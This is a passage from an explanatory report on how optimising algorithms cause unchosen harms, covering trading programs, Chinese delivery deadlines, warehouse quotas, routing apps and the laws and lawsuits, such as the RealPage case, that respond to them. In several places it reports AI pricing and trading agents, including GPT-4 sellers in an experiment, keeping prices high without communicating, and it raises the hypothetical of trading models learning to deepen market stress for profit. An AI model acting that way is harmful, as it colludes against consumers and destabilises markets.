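Den Boer and colleagues' objections to pricing simulations apply here too, since all the traders use the same algorithm and learn together over a long time. Slow learning matters less in finance, because hedge funds often train such software in simulated markets before using it. Dou and colleagues also point out that the SEC has approved a Nasdaq order type that uses reinforcement learning, but they have not shown that real funds' programs collude. In April 2025, the Bank of England's Financial Policy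 Committee raised a different concern, also hypothetical, that trading models might learn that they profit from market stress and act to increase it.

### Pauses, limits and tests

The 1987 commission recommended "circuit breakers", which halt trading after a large fall, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Proposes Single Agency to Oversee Wall St* (1988). Federal Reserve History explains that the New York Stock Exchange now halts trading when the S&P 500 falls by 7%, 13% or 20%. The market-wide rules then in force did not stop trading on 6 May 2010. Regulators then introduced pauses for individual shares, and later limits on how far a share can move from its recent average price.

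Prices turned almost immediately after the five-second E-mini pause, and CME Group credits the pause with giving buyers time to return. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that published reports of trades in a large S&P 500 fund had become increasingly delayed. Shortly after the pause, the delay reached 90 seconds and the system began to label those trades as late. Traders may have come back because they could trust the data again. Because the two changes happened so close together, a single crash can't show which one mattered.

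Halts can also do harm. In January 2016 China introduced market-wide halts at falls of 5% and 7%. These closed the market on two of the first four trading days, and the authorities suspended the halts amid suspicion that investors were rushing to sell before trading stopped. In the United States, SEC staff counted 1,278 pauses in 471 shares and funds on 24 August 2015. When trading is paused in some of the shares a fund holds, traders can't easily work out what the fund is worth, which discourages the trading that keeps its price in line with that value.

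Pre-trade checks reject orders that are too large or that would take a firm past its limits. The SEC had required brokers to have them for about a year when Knight failed, but Knight's were inadequate. Citigroup's checks partly worked in May 2022, when a trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion. British regulators found that the bank's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to a trading program, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order, and European share prices briefly fell.

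After the Flash Crash, an advisory committee wanted firms to show they had evaluated how their algorithms would behave in very volatile markets, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. The European Union has required firms to test trading algorithms since 2018. Such tests are most useful if the simulated market reacts to the algorithm's trades. A replay of old prices would have shown the 2010 program selling its 9% of trading volume smoothly, because recorded prices don't fall when a program sells.

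None of these controls would catch the traders that Dou and colleagues simulated, because those traders place smaller orders than they would under competition and move prices too little rather than too much.

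## What goes wrong when deliveries, routes and shifts are optimised?

The selling program of 2010 sold at a pace based on trading volume, which its own sales had helped to increase. Chinese food-delivery platforms may have created a similar feedback loop by basing deadlines on speeds that earlier deadlines had forced riders to reach.

### Deadlines that tighten themselves

Meituan and Ele.me, China's two biggest food-delivery platforms, deliver restaurant meals by electric scooter. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* published Lai's *Delivery Riders, Trapped in the System* after a six-month investigation. A former Meituan station manager recalled three notices in which the company told riders to speed up. The maximum time allowed for a three-kilometre delivery fell from 60 minutes in 2016 to 45 in 2017 and 38 in 2018.

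Delivery riders broke traffic laws to keep up with their orders. One rider in Shanghai rode against the traffic on almost every order and reckoned this saved him five minutes each time. Another estimated that he would complete only half as many orders a day if he obeyed the rules. Freelance riders lost half the delivery fee if they were even one second late.

Sun Ping, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who had studied the riders since 2017, told Lai that their speeding also trained the software. Each rushed trip adds a short delivery time to the data. As the recorded times fall, the algorithm shortens the deadlines again.

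A simplified version of this feedback loop needs only two lines:

recorded time = deadline − b

next deadline = recorded time + m

Here b is the margin riders leave to avoid being late, and m is the allowance the platform adds to recorded trip times when it sets the next deadline, so each update changes the deadline by m − b. Suppose a lawful trip takes 40 minutes, m is 3 minutes and b is 5. If the first deadline is 43 minutes, riders aim for 38, and the next deadline is 41. They then aim for 36, and the deadline drops to 39. After two updates, riders who obey the law are late every time. The deadline keeps falling until riders can't go any faster.

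Harsh fines make this worse, because riders with more to lose from being late will leave a bigger margin. Cautious riders may also quit, which removes their slower trips from the data.

Nobody outside the companies has confirmed that the software worked this way. The platforms' algorithm teams refused to discuss it with Lai, and the manager's three notices suggest that people at Meituan decided on at least some of the cuts. They may have concluded from the faster times that riders could manage with less time, which would be the same loop with a manager making the cuts instead of the software. Or they may have wanted to beat Ele.me.

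The deadlines also push riders to speed, although speeding over three kilometres saves less than three minutes out of 38. The ride takes about seven minutes at 25 km/h, the legal limit for electric bicycles, and four and a half at 40 km/h, which the riders' scooters could typically reach. Much of the time not spent riding goes on waiting for restaurants to cook and for lifts to arrive. One 74-storey tower in Chongqing opened a single goods lift to riders, who could wait more than ten minutes to go up and as long again to come down. A Meituan algorithm expert had admitted that past orders don't reliably show how long a restaurant needs to prepare a meal. When the cooking took longer than predicted, the rider had to make up the time on the road, because that was the only part of the job he controlled.

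Shanghai police counted 325 accidents involving food and parcel couriers in the first half of 2019, with five deaths and 324 injuries, according to Caixin's *Driven by Algorithms, Food Giants' Delivery Riders Win Small Reprieve* (2020). The figures don't show how much of this danger came from shorter deadlines, because the numbers of riders and orders were also growing.

The optimisation brought gains. Meituan's engineers wrote in 2017 that better dispatching let four riders do the work of five, and the average delivery in China took ten minutes less in 2019 than in 2016. Customers evidently cared about delivery times. PHBS's *Faster Deliveries and Smarter Order Assignments for an On-Demand Meal Delivery Platform* (2021), the abstract of a talk at a Chinese business school, describes two months of orders in Hangzhou in 2015. Early deliveries were associated with customers ordering again,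 but late ones had a much stronger effect in the opposite direction. A platform therefore had a commercial reason to punish lateness, although it could also have reduced lateness by promising later delivery times.

### From fines to points

Meituan had tried to make riders safer before the investigation came out, but it mostly added rules and left the deadlines unchanged. Its app sometimes stopped giving a rider new orders until he had watched a safety video. One rider who pulled over to watch during the lunchtime rush was hit by a speeding bicycle and sprained his ankle.

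The day after the article appeared, Meituan promised riders eight extra minutes per delivery, slightly more than it had taken away in 2018. Ele.me added a button that let customers offer five or ten more minutes, and people complained that the company was shifting its responsibility to customers. Riders had already begun to organise. Chuang (2020), a group that translated the investigation into English, cites a count of ten strikes by food-delivery riders in 2017 and at least 45 in 2019.

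Sixth Tone's *China Pushes Food Delivery Giants to Strengthen Workers' Rights* (2021) reports that in July 2021 seven government agencies told platforms to relax their deadlines and not to judge riders by the strictest algorithm. That September, Meituan explained that it calculated four different delivery times for each order and gave the rider the longest. This can stop faster riding from leading to ever shorter deadlines if at least one of the four times doesn't depend on how fast people have been riding.

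Fines for late deliveries lasted longer. They took 7% to 15% of riders' monthly income, according to an industry white paper cited by iChongqing. In December 2024 Meituan began replacing them with points for freelance riders in Quanzhou, and by the following August the trial covered 22 cities, according to Sixth Tone's *Never Too Late*. Reports differ on whether the company finished the change in late 2025 or in 2026. On 26 November 2026 China's trade union federation announced that 18 platforms had signed agreements on their algorithms, covering more than 25 million workers. By then Meituan and Taobao Shangou (formerly Ele.me) had ended late fines altogether.

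Meituan's new system works like points on a driving licence: riders who are late too often must take training or stop accepting orders for a while (Zhao, 2026, *Late Fines for Riders Come to an End*). Repeated lateness can still cost them money, but a single late meal doesn't, so they have less reason to leave a large safety margin. *Meituan and Taobao Shangou Scrap Late-Delivery Deductions* (China Ningbo Net, 2026) reports that in some trial cities the rate of late orders rose by only about 0.8% and complaints fell by 12%, but it doesn't name the source of those figures. One rider told the site that he no longer panicked at red lights, while another said he would still like five or ten more minutes.

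Two changes in 2026 deal with the deadlines more directly. Since 31 July, apps in parts of Suzhou have used live traffic-light data to extend riders' deadlines by the time they spend at red lights, and Meituan expects this to cover more than a million riders by the end of the year. Riders covered by the change no longer gain time by running red lights, though they still can by speeding. The platforms also said they would assume an average speed of no more than 15 km/h when they estimate arrival times for customers, according to Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026). At that speed, the estimate for a three-kilometre trip would be at least 12 minutes, even if riders had recently covered the distance faster.

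Meituan has also tried to reduce the delays themselves. It gave some restaurants free devices to help manage when meals are ready and adjusted its dispatching, and riders' waiting time there fell by 18%, according to Yunfei (2026), in *Meituan Advances Its Algorithm Reforms*. That is the company's own figure, but the approach makes sense, because riders who wait less at restaurants have less need to rush on the road. The companies' announcements don't include accidents per million deliveries before and after these changes, which would be the most useful figure.

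### Shifts that follow the customers

Scheduling software can squeeze a worker's week, much as deadlines squeeze the time within a job. It forecasts how many customers a shop will have each hour, then looks for the cheapest set of shifts that will serve them, often using a method derived from Dantzig's linear programming.

Suppose a shop needs two assistants for most of the day and five between noon and two. It could employ three more people for eight-hour shifts and pay for 24 hours to cover six hours of extra work. Or it could bring three people in for two hours each and pay for six. The second plan saves the shop 18 hours' wages, but each assistant may spend an hour travelling to earn two hours' pay. They may also lose a Saturday shift if the demand forecast changes on Thursday. The objective includes only the wage bill, so neither the travel time nor the lost shift affects which schedule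 is chosen.

The sociologists Daniel Schneider and Kristen Harknett surveyed almost 28,000 hourly workers at 80 large American shop and restaurant chains. In results published in 2019, workers with unstable schedules slept worse and were more distressed, and these problems were more strongly linked to unstable schedules than to low pay. But people who are already struggling may end up in the jobs with the worst schedules, so a survey can't establish that the schedules cause these problems.

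An experiment at the clothing chain Gap provides better evidence. Joan Williams, Susan Lambert, Saravanan Kesavan and their colleagues worked with 28 shops around San Francisco and Chicago for 35 weeks in 2015 and 2016. All the shops had begun publishing schedules two weeks ahead and had dropped on-call shifts, which made people keep time free without knowing whether they would work. In 19 shops chosen at random, managers also tried to give people the same shifts each week, with more regular start and finish times. They offered a core group at least 20 hours a week, let staff swap shifts through an app, and added staff when extra help seemed likely to pay for itself.

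The first report, in 2018, estimated that median sales rose by 7% compared with the other nine shops. A later analysis in *Management Science* put the increase at 3.3%. It also found that labour hours fell by 1.8%, so sales per labour hour rose by about 5%. The researchers also found that employees slept better.

These are large gains for a shop, but the experiment was small, and it can't separate the effect of steadier hours from that of the extra staffing. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that efficiency requires unstable shifts. A schedule that minimised wages apparently left Gap with worse-run shops, much as McKean's delivery department could reduce the firm's profits by choosing the cheapest lorries. The researchers also found that much of the instability came from head office, which changed promotions at short notice and sent inaccurate information about deliveries, problems that better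 forecasts of customer numbers wouldn't have fixed.

### How fast can a warehouse worker go?

At Gap, the cost left out of the optimisation also hurt the company. In a warehouse, however, an injured worker may bear most of the cost of a target that is profitable for the company.

Amazon records how many items its warehouse workers handle. In December 2024 the staff of a US Senate committee chaired by Bernie Sanders published a report based partly on the company's internal documents. One internal study, Project Soteria, covered the early months of the pandemic, when Amazon had temporarily stopped disciplining people for working too slowly. It linked speed to injuries and recommended making the pause permanent, but senior managers refused. Another team estimated that someone picking items off shelves could safely handle about 1,940 in a ten-hour shift, or one every 19 seconds, but Amazon didn't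 adopt that limit.

Amazon says that the Soteria analysis was flawed and that its rate of recorded injuries in the United States had fallen by 28% since 2019. The pandemic also changed much else in its warehouses, including the number of new workers, so the pause in discipline wasn't a clean experiment. But Amazon's own safety staff wrote the analysis for their managers, not for a court, which makes its conclusion harder to dismiss. It also means Amazon had been told that speed and injuries were connected.

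Gordon Burtch, Brad Greenwood and Kiron Ravindran compared Amazon warehouses with and without robots that carry shelves to the workers. Severe injuries were about 40% less common in the robotic warehouses, while less severe ones were 77% more common. The robots take over much of the walking and heavy lifting, and the remaining workers repeat the same few movements at a faster pace. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much weight severe injuries get relative to less severe ones, and a target of items per hour doesn't include that weighting.

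### Boston's school bells

An optimiser can also fail when its designers have thought hard about other people's interests. In 2017 Boston's public schools asked for help planning their bus routes, and three MIT researchers, Dimitris Bertsimas, Arthur Delarue and Sebastien Martin, wrote software to do it. The city removed 50 buses and saved about $5 million a year without making the service worse.

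The researchers then worked on school start times. Spreading these over the morning saves money because a bus that has finished one school's run can do another. With start times at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, one bus may be able to serve three schools. But this means some schools have to start early, and there is good medical evidence that teenagers shouldn't. The software searched for timetables that balanced the cost of buses against teenagers' sleep and other goals the city had chosen.

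Its solution was excellent by those standards. The share of high-school pupils starting before eight would have fallen from 74% to 6%, and fewer young children would have gone home after four in the afternoon. In December 2017 the city announced the new times for the following autumn. About 85% of schools would have changed their hours, some by around two hours. Many primary schools would have started at about 7:15 and finished in the early afternoon, while parents were still at work. The city withdrew the plan after two weeks of protests.

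Joi Ito, who then ran MIT's Media Lab, and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union argued that people shouldn't blame an algorithm for doing what school officials had asked. They were right that the software had worked, and that the old timetable was also unfair in ways people had become used to. But families had arranged jobs and childcare around the old times. The city had surveyed them about which start times they preferred, but their answers didn't show whether they would accept a 7:15 start for a seven-year-old so that other people's teenagers could get more sleep. The researchers could calculate how many buses each extra hour of sleep would require, but not whether parents would agree to the exchange.

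The bus routes survived, probably because hardly any family had to reorganise its day around them.

### When everybody takes the fastest route

In 1968 the German mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that things can go wrong in a surprising way when drivers choose their own routes, rather than having one planner choose for everybody, as in Boston.

Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a town each morning. They can go through junction A or junction B:

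| Road | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Start to A | number of cars ÷ 100 |
| A to finish | 45 |
| Start to B | 45 |
| B to finish | number of cars ÷ 100 |

The drivers split evenly between the routes, because otherwise some could save time by switching. With 2,000 cars on each route, each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

Now the town opens a shortcut from A to B that is so quick we can count it as zero minutes. The first driver to use it takes 20 + 0 + 20 = 40 minutes. Others follow, because even with all 4,000 cars on it, the road from the start to A takes only 40 minutes, compared with 45 for the road from the start to B. The same is true of the second half of the journey. So everyone ends up on the shortcut and takes 40 + 0 + 40 = 80 minutes. Going back to the old route would take a driver 85 minutes, so nobody does.

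Closing the shortcut would save each driver 15 minutes. A planner who could assign routes would do slightly better by keeping it open and sending exactly 500 cars through it. Those drivers would take 45 minutes and the other 3,500 would take 67.5, for an average of 64.7. Compared with closing the shortcut, that plan would save only about 20 seconds on average, and 3,500 drivers would have a slower journey.

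Real road networks can have the same problem. In 2008 Hyejin Youn, Michael Gastner and Hawoong Jeong modelled the main roads of Boston, New York and London and found that letting each driver choose their own fastest route could waste up to 30% of travel time. They also found that closing certain streets would shorten travel times. They calculated these results from maps and assumed traffic, and did not test them by closing real streets.

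Navigation apps usually look for the fastest route for each user, as Braess's drivers do for themselves. They also show people shortcuts that only locals used to know. Jérôme Thai, Nicolas Laurent-Brouty and Alexandre Bayen simulated roads in Los Angeles in 2016 and found that as more drivers used such apps, more traffic moved from the motorways onto small roads that weren't built for it. In January 2018 Leonia, New Jersey, a small town close to a bridge into New York, closed about 60 side streets to outsiders at rush hour, saying that apps were sending commuters through them. A judge later struck down the ban.

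Complaints about the side-street problem are well documented, and the problem is plausible in theory, but measurements of it are scarce. A town can count cars on a quiet street before and after apps became popular, but traffic was growing anyway, so the counts don't isolate the effect of the apps. It isn't even clear whether the apps make traffic better or worse across a whole city. In 2021 Google researchers simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that people using Google Maps saved 6.5% of their travel time and 1.7% of their carbon dioxide emissions. Google has an interest in that result, and the study used the light traffic of the pandemic, when a diversion is least likely to cause a new jam. Even so, an app that steers drivers away from a blocked motorway can clearly help the people still stuck on it. Braess's example shows that individual optimisation can harm everybody, but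 it doesn't show that this usually happens.

A company that plans for its own fleet avoids part of the problem, because it pays for the delays its vans cause one another. The American parcel firm UPS says that its routing software, ORION, saves about 100 million miles of driving and 10 million gallons of fuel a year. Residents also benefit from cleaner air and fewer vans. They would benefit less if a plan saved fuel by giving drivers no time to park safely.

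### Rules for algorithmic managers

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, adopted in October 2024, regulates software that manages people who work through digital platforms, such as food couriers and ride-hailing drivers. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them, and must review the effects of those systems at least every two years. A person must decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account. Workers can demand an explanation of important decisions and ask for a review. Platforms may not process data about workers' emotional states or use data to predict whether they will join a union.

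Most of these rights help with individual decisions. A rider can challenge his suspension, but a human reviewer may find that he was in fact late 20 times, because the deadline was impossible. The directive's safety rules go further. They require platforms to assess the risk of accidents and stress from their automated systems, and forbid using those systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers, which could apply to a deadline that tightens itself. However, the safety rules protect only people who count as employees, whereas the rules on transparency and human review also cover the self-employed. Employment status therefore matters a great deal, and the directive makes national law presume that a worker is an employee when the facts show that the platform controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise.

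Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. A directive binds governments first, so in a country that has missed the deadline, a courier generally can't rely on the directive against a private company and has to wait for the national law.

Gap's shop assistants and Amazon's warehouse workers would fall outside these rules even in Europe, because they don't work through a platform. In December 2025 the European Parliament asked the Commission to propose rules on algorithmic management for workplaces in general. Some places in the United States already regulate specific practices. Seattle requires large shop and restaurant chains to publish schedules two weeks ahead and to pay extra for late changes. Harknett, Schneider and Véronique Irwin found that workers there slept better and felt more secure after the law took effect.

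China relies more on negotiation and scoring. Shanghai's market regulator, in *Reply to Deputies' Proposal No. 0607* (2026), says that Meituan now gives riders a safety score based partly on accidents and traffic offences. Riders with low scores get fewer orders or compulsory training. The score adds safety to the objective, but it again penalises the rider for an offence that the delivery deadline may have encouraged.

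Since 2022, California has required warehouses to tell workers their quotas in writing and has banned quotas that leave no time for meals or the toilet. In 2024 the state fined Amazon $5.9 million for failing to give this notice at two warehouses. Amazon appealed, saying it had no fixed quotas because it compared workers with their colleagues. The state's labour commissioner replied that this was exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent. When a worker's target depends on her colleagues' pace, it rises each time they speed up to protect their jobs.

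## Who is responsible for an outcome that nobody chose?

California could fine Amazon without proving that anybody wanted warehouse quotas to keep rising, because the offence was failing to give workers written notice of the quotas. Other laws require more. A prosecutor in a price-fixing case has to prove that competitors agreed with each other, a fraud case requires intent to deceive, and a person who sues over a harmful product usually has to show that it was defective or that its maker was careless. A learned system can cause harm without clearly meeting any of these tests. Two pricing programs may keep prices high even though their owners have never been in contact, and a feed may keep a teenager awake even though its software works as its engineers planned.

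### Why it is legal to follow a rival's price

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a firm can't break it alone. If the owners of two petrol stations meet and agree on a price, they have committed a crime. If each owner instead watches the other's sign and keeps their own price high because they expect the other to match any cut, they have made no agreement. In 1993 the US Supreme Court described such tacit collusion as "not in itself unlawful".

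Drivers pay the same in both cases. In 1962 the Harvard law professor Donald Turner gave a practical reason for the distinction. A court that banned tacit collusion would have to order the firms to do something else, and it is hard to say what. Managers cannot set prices sensibly without considering how rivals will react, and a court that set the price would become a price regulator. Richard Posner replied in 1969 that each seller in effect invites the others to keep prices high and they accept by doing so, which he thought was enough to count as an agreement. But as an appeal judge in 2015 he ruled in favour of mobile phone companies accused of fixing the price of text messages, because the evidence fitted tacit collusion as well as it fitted a conspiracy.

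Turner's objection is weaker when software sets the price. A judge can't order a manager to forget a rival's price, but she can order a firm to remove it from its program's inputs. The economist Joseph Harrington has proposed banning pricing programs with certain features, such as a rule that punishes rivals for cutting prices. Investigators would look for those features in the code or test the program with artificial data. Such a ban would probably be hard to write, because some programs in the pricing simulations kept prices high without punishing anyone, and others reacted to a rival's price rise in much the same way as to a cut.

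People who agree to fix prices are still responsible if software sets those prices. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, pleaded guilty to fixing prices with other sellers and writing code to carry out the agreement. Responsibility is harder to judge when competitors never speak to each other but all buy pricing software from the same supplier.

Lawyers compare this arrangement to a wheel. The supplier is the hub, its customers are the spokes, and an agreement among the customers would be the rim. Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the US Justice Department, explains in *Old Crime, New Code*, a speech from May 2026, that these cases depend on whether the customers had such an agreement. In December 2024 a Seattle judge allowed a price-fixing case over the property software Yardi to go ahead. In two cases about hotel software, judges dismissed the claims mainly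 because the plaintiffs had not described an agreement among the hotels.

### RealPage and the rent

RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to the owners and managers of apartment buildings. *Court Sides with Attorney General Rayfield* (Nguyen, 2026) summarises the lawsuit that the Justice Department and several states brought in 2024. The plaintiffs allege that landlords had to give RealPage information that competitors normally keep secret, including their rents, their discounts and which apartments were about to become available. RealPage allegedly pooled this information, used it to recommend rents, and pushed managers to accept the recommendations automatically.

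A landlord who doesn't know how many apartments across the street will soon be empty may cut the rent to be safe. Software with access to the neighbour's leases can show when that cut is unnecessary. It can also show when the neighbour is giving discounts, so shared data could in principle lower some rents.

The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim found signs of both effects in data from 2005 to 2019. Buildings that used pricing software raised rents more in booms and lowered them more in slumps than nearby buildings did. But rents were higher in markets where more landlords used the software, and the pattern fitted landlords maximising their joint profits better than it fitted competition. They estimated the extra cost at about $25 a month for each apartment. In December 2024 the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated it at $70 a month, or $3.8 billion in total for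 2023. The council worked for an administration that was suing RealPage, and both estimates depend on a model of what competitive rents would have been.

The Justice Department settled with RealPage in November 2025. Fortune (2025) reports that the company would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets out what it must change instead:

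- When the software recommends a rent, it may not use other owners' private data, except in limited cases such as a building with little history of its own.
- RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and don't come from leases still in force. The models may not pick out local effects in any area smaller than a state.
- If the software limits how far a recommendation can move in a day, the limit on cuts must be the same as the limit on rises.
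- The software may not lower the number of leases it aims for when it calculates expected revenue.
- RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations.

The rule on daily limits shows how a small setting can favour high rents. Suppose the most profitable rent falls from $2,000 to $1,800, and the software can lower its recommendation by at most 1% a day but raise it by up to 5%. The recommendation will take 11 days to reach $1,800 but, if demand then recovers, only three to return to $2,000. These limits are invented, but the Justice Department alleged that some of RealPage's features restricted price cuts.

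The fourth rule directly addresses the software's objective, since a monopolist might leave some apartments empty to raise the rent on the others. Otherwise, RealPage's software can go on maximising each landlord's revenue. Competing landlords may also still use the same program, which leaves some of the risk of a shared adviser, though the judgment reduces it by banning RealPage from using the same artificial demand curve for different owners in one metropolitan area.

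A court-appointed monitor can inspect the code and training records for three years, and the government can extend this by up to 18 months. The government can also reopen the case within five years if it decides the remedy was too weak. But the monitor's reports normally stay within the government, so tenants may never learn whether the changes lowered rents.

The Justice Department defended these terms against criticism from a group that wanted tougher enforcement (Perlman, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*, 2026). A federal judge in North Carolina approved them in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). The states' part of the lawsuit continues, and the court refused to dismiss it at the start of October (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Announces Court Win in Continuing Antitrust Lawsuit Against RealPage*, 2026).

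Renters had brought their own class action against RealPage and about 50 large landlords. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reports that a Tennessee court has approved settlements. The fund is less than a tenth of the White House estimate for 2023 alone, and covers people who rented at any time over seven years. Angeion Group's official settlement site, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, notes that the defendants deny wrongdoing and that the court did not decide who was right. The District of Columbia was due to put its case to a jury in March 2027, but Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed* reports that the judge has cancelled that date. So RealPage has had to change its software before any of these courts has ruled on whether the old version was illegal.

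### California and New York write new rules

California's AB 325 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to every industry. It covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to influence prices. The law prohibits using or supplying one as part of a conspiracy, which was probably illegal already. It adds a ban on coercing another business into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends. It also makes cases easier to start, because plaintiffs no longer have to include facts in the complaint that tend to rule out independent action by each firm, a requirement that often defeats such claims in federal courts.

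New York went further, but only for housing. Its law, which came into force in December 2025, bans landlords from setting rents with software that collects prices or lease details from two or more owners, processes them and recommends what to charge. A tenant or prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the landlords agreed with each other. The ban also covers software that uses public data, whereas the RealPage settlement still allows the software to use rents that anyone can find on a website.

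RealPage sued, arguing that the First Amendment protects its recommendations as speech. In 2026, a federal judge in Manhattan granted a preliminary injunction that stops New York from enforcing part of its rent software law while the case continues. Law360's *RealPage Wins Injunction Against NY Rent Software Law* reports that the judge thought the company only "marginally" likely to win on the First Amendment argument. The attorney general has asked the judge to reconsider, and RealPage has opposed the request, according to Law360's *RealPage Says NY Can't Get Redo For Blocked Software Law*.

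### "The model did it"

In his speech, Glad told companies that use a language model to set prices that "The model did it" is not compliance. In his view, a person's intent depends on what they knew and what they did with that knowledge, regardless of who or what wrote the pricing rule. If two competitors fed private data into the same model, each knowing that its data would affect the advice the other received, Glad would start his investigation with those facts. He also warned that engineers and product managers could face charges personally, and that software leaves more records than a secret meeting does.

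Glad's speech has no legal force, and he said he was not announcing a theory for bringing charges. His example also depends on shared data, whereas the GPT-4 sellers in Fish and colleagues' experiment kept prices high with no information about each other except past market results. If their owners had never communicated and had asked only for profit, it would be hard to find either an agreement or a guilty intention.

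Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*, want regulators to examine the instructions firms give AI models. They had two copies of Google's Gemini, acting as competing firms, choose how much of two products to make. When the instructions stressed efficiency, each firm specialised in a different product after two rounds. When the instructions stressed beating the competitor, the firms had only partly specialised after five. Jain and Kiran propose that firms disclose their instructions and test different wordings in simulations before using a model to set prices. The experiment lasted only ten rounds for each wording, and specialising is not always harmful. But the proposal also fits the GPT-4 results, in which changing a few lines of text changed prices a lot.

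Such tests would also change what the owner knows. A manager can plausibly say that her software's price increases surprised her, unless she had seen it raise prices in a simulation and went ahead anyway. Facebook was in a similar position once its own tests had shown what its formula was spreading.

### Europe's duty to look for harm

The European Union's Digital Services Act puts duties on platforms before anyone proves harm. Every online platform except the smallest must explain in its terms the main parameters of its recommender and why some matter more than others. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also:

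- assess each year whether their design, including their recommenders, creates systemic risks, for example to children, elections or mental health;
- take reasonable steps to reduce those risks;
- pay for a yearly independent audit and give regulators and approved researchers access to data;
- offer at least one version of each recommender that doesn't rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone will like.

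The European Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for breaking these rules.

The duty to explain is weaker than it looks, because a platform could write that it considers how likely someone is to reply to a post without revealing that a reply counts 27 times as much as a like. The duty to assess risk is stronger, because it doesn't depend on intention. To act against TikTok over addictive design, the Commission has to show that the company failed to assess the risk properly or do enough about it. It doesn't have to prove that anyone wanted children to stay up late, or that a particular child became ill. In its preliminary findings of February 2026, the Commission accused TikTok of disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spent on the app at night. TikTok can respond before the Commission makes a final decision.

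In an earlier case, the Commission opened proceedings in April 2024 over TikTok Lite, a version of the app that rewarded people in France and Spain with points for watching videos and inviting friends. TikTok had launched the rewards without first giving the Commission a risk assessment. By August, less than four months after the case opened, it had promised to withdraw them permanently from the EU. Rewards are easy to remove because they are separate from the feed. The Commission's broader case against Meta, opened in May 2024, concerns whether the designs of Facebook and Instagram encourage addiction in children.

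### American juries and Section 230

In the United States, platforms sued over their feeds can defend themselves with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating a platform as the publisher or speaker of what its users post. If a newspaper prints a libellous letter, the victim can sue the newspaper, but if Facebook shows a libellous post, the victim generally has to sue the person who wrote it.

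Plaintiffs have therefore blamed the platforms' own designs. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed parents to sue Snapchat over a filter that displayed a user's speed, after three young men died in a high-speed car crash. The parents' claim didn't depend on the content of any post. In the Los Angeles trial of March 2026, the young woman's lawyers won with the same approach, objecting to features such as endless scrolling and autoplay on Instagram and YouTube. In the same month a jury in New Mexico ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a case the state brought under its consumer protection law.

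However, design and content are hard to separate, because endless scrolling keeps people up only if the content interests them. Appeals courts have disagreed about whether Section 230 covers recommendations. In 2024, one court held that TikTok's choice to recommend a dangerous "challenge" to a ten-year-old girl, who died attempting it, was TikTok's own speech and so was not protected. In 2025, another court held that Facebook's ranking of posts was part of publishing, and dismissed a claim over racist material. If the first court is right, platforms lose Section 230 protection for what they recommend but gain a stronger claim that the First Amendment protects their recommendations.

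The law of negligence offers a way to hold a company responsible for harm that it didn't want. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand wrote that a person is careless if they leave out a precaution when

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Suppose that switching off autoplay at night would cost a service $3 a year in advertising for each teenager. If it also removed a one-in-1,000 risk of an illness that costs $20,000, P × L would be $20 and the service would be careless not to do it. If the true risk were one in 10,000, P × L would be $2 and the service could reasonably leave autoplay on. The best experiments on feeds can't yet measure such small risks, so two sensible juries could decide the same case differently.

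### Rules in China, a proposal in Australia

China has regulated recommenders' objectives more directly than Europe or the United States has. Its rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, forbid models that lead users into addiction or excessive spending. Services must let people switch off personalised recommendations and delete the labels the software uses to describe them. Services that can influence public opinion must register their algorithms with the authorities. Services must also promote "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy". The government can therefore impose its own objectives on feeds as well as correct those that companies choose, and users have no independent way to challenge its decisions.

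eNCA's *Amusing or addictive?* (2026) reports that Australia's proposed "my feed, my way" plan would require social media companies to let people opt out of the algorithm and see updates from friends, family and pages they follow. The companies would also have to protect under-18s from pornography, bullying and content that encourages eating disorders. But the opt-out may not attract many users. In a 2025 survey of more than 6,000 people across six countries, about 20% said they would turn personalised recommendations off, and some of them probably would not do it.

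### Four things a law can aim at

| Target of the rule | Example | What it can detect | How a company can get round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | China's ban on addictive models | A harmful goal written into the formula | Use a permitted proxy that has the same effect |
| Outcome | A fine if children's night-time use rises (invented) | Harm from any cause, planned or not | Shift the harm to something nobody measures |
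| Process | Europe's risk assessments and audits | Risks that the company knew about and ignored | Complete the paperwork and change little |
| User's choice | Australia's proposed opt-out | Whether people prefer another feed | Hide the switch or make the alternative worse |

A rule about the objective works best when lawmakers know exactly which part of the system causes the harm, as with private data in rent software. They rarely know this about feeds. Franck and Peitz sort the objectives that can bias a recommendation into three groups. The first group brings in money now, through sponsored listings or the platform's own products, and the second brings it in later, by keeping users engaged or making them dependent on the company's other services. The third covers influence, welfare and safety. A ban on one objective does not restrict the others. The EU's Digital Markets Act, for example,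 forbids the largest platforms from ranking their own products more favourably than similar ones from other companies, but a platform could still favour an outside seller that pays a higher commission.

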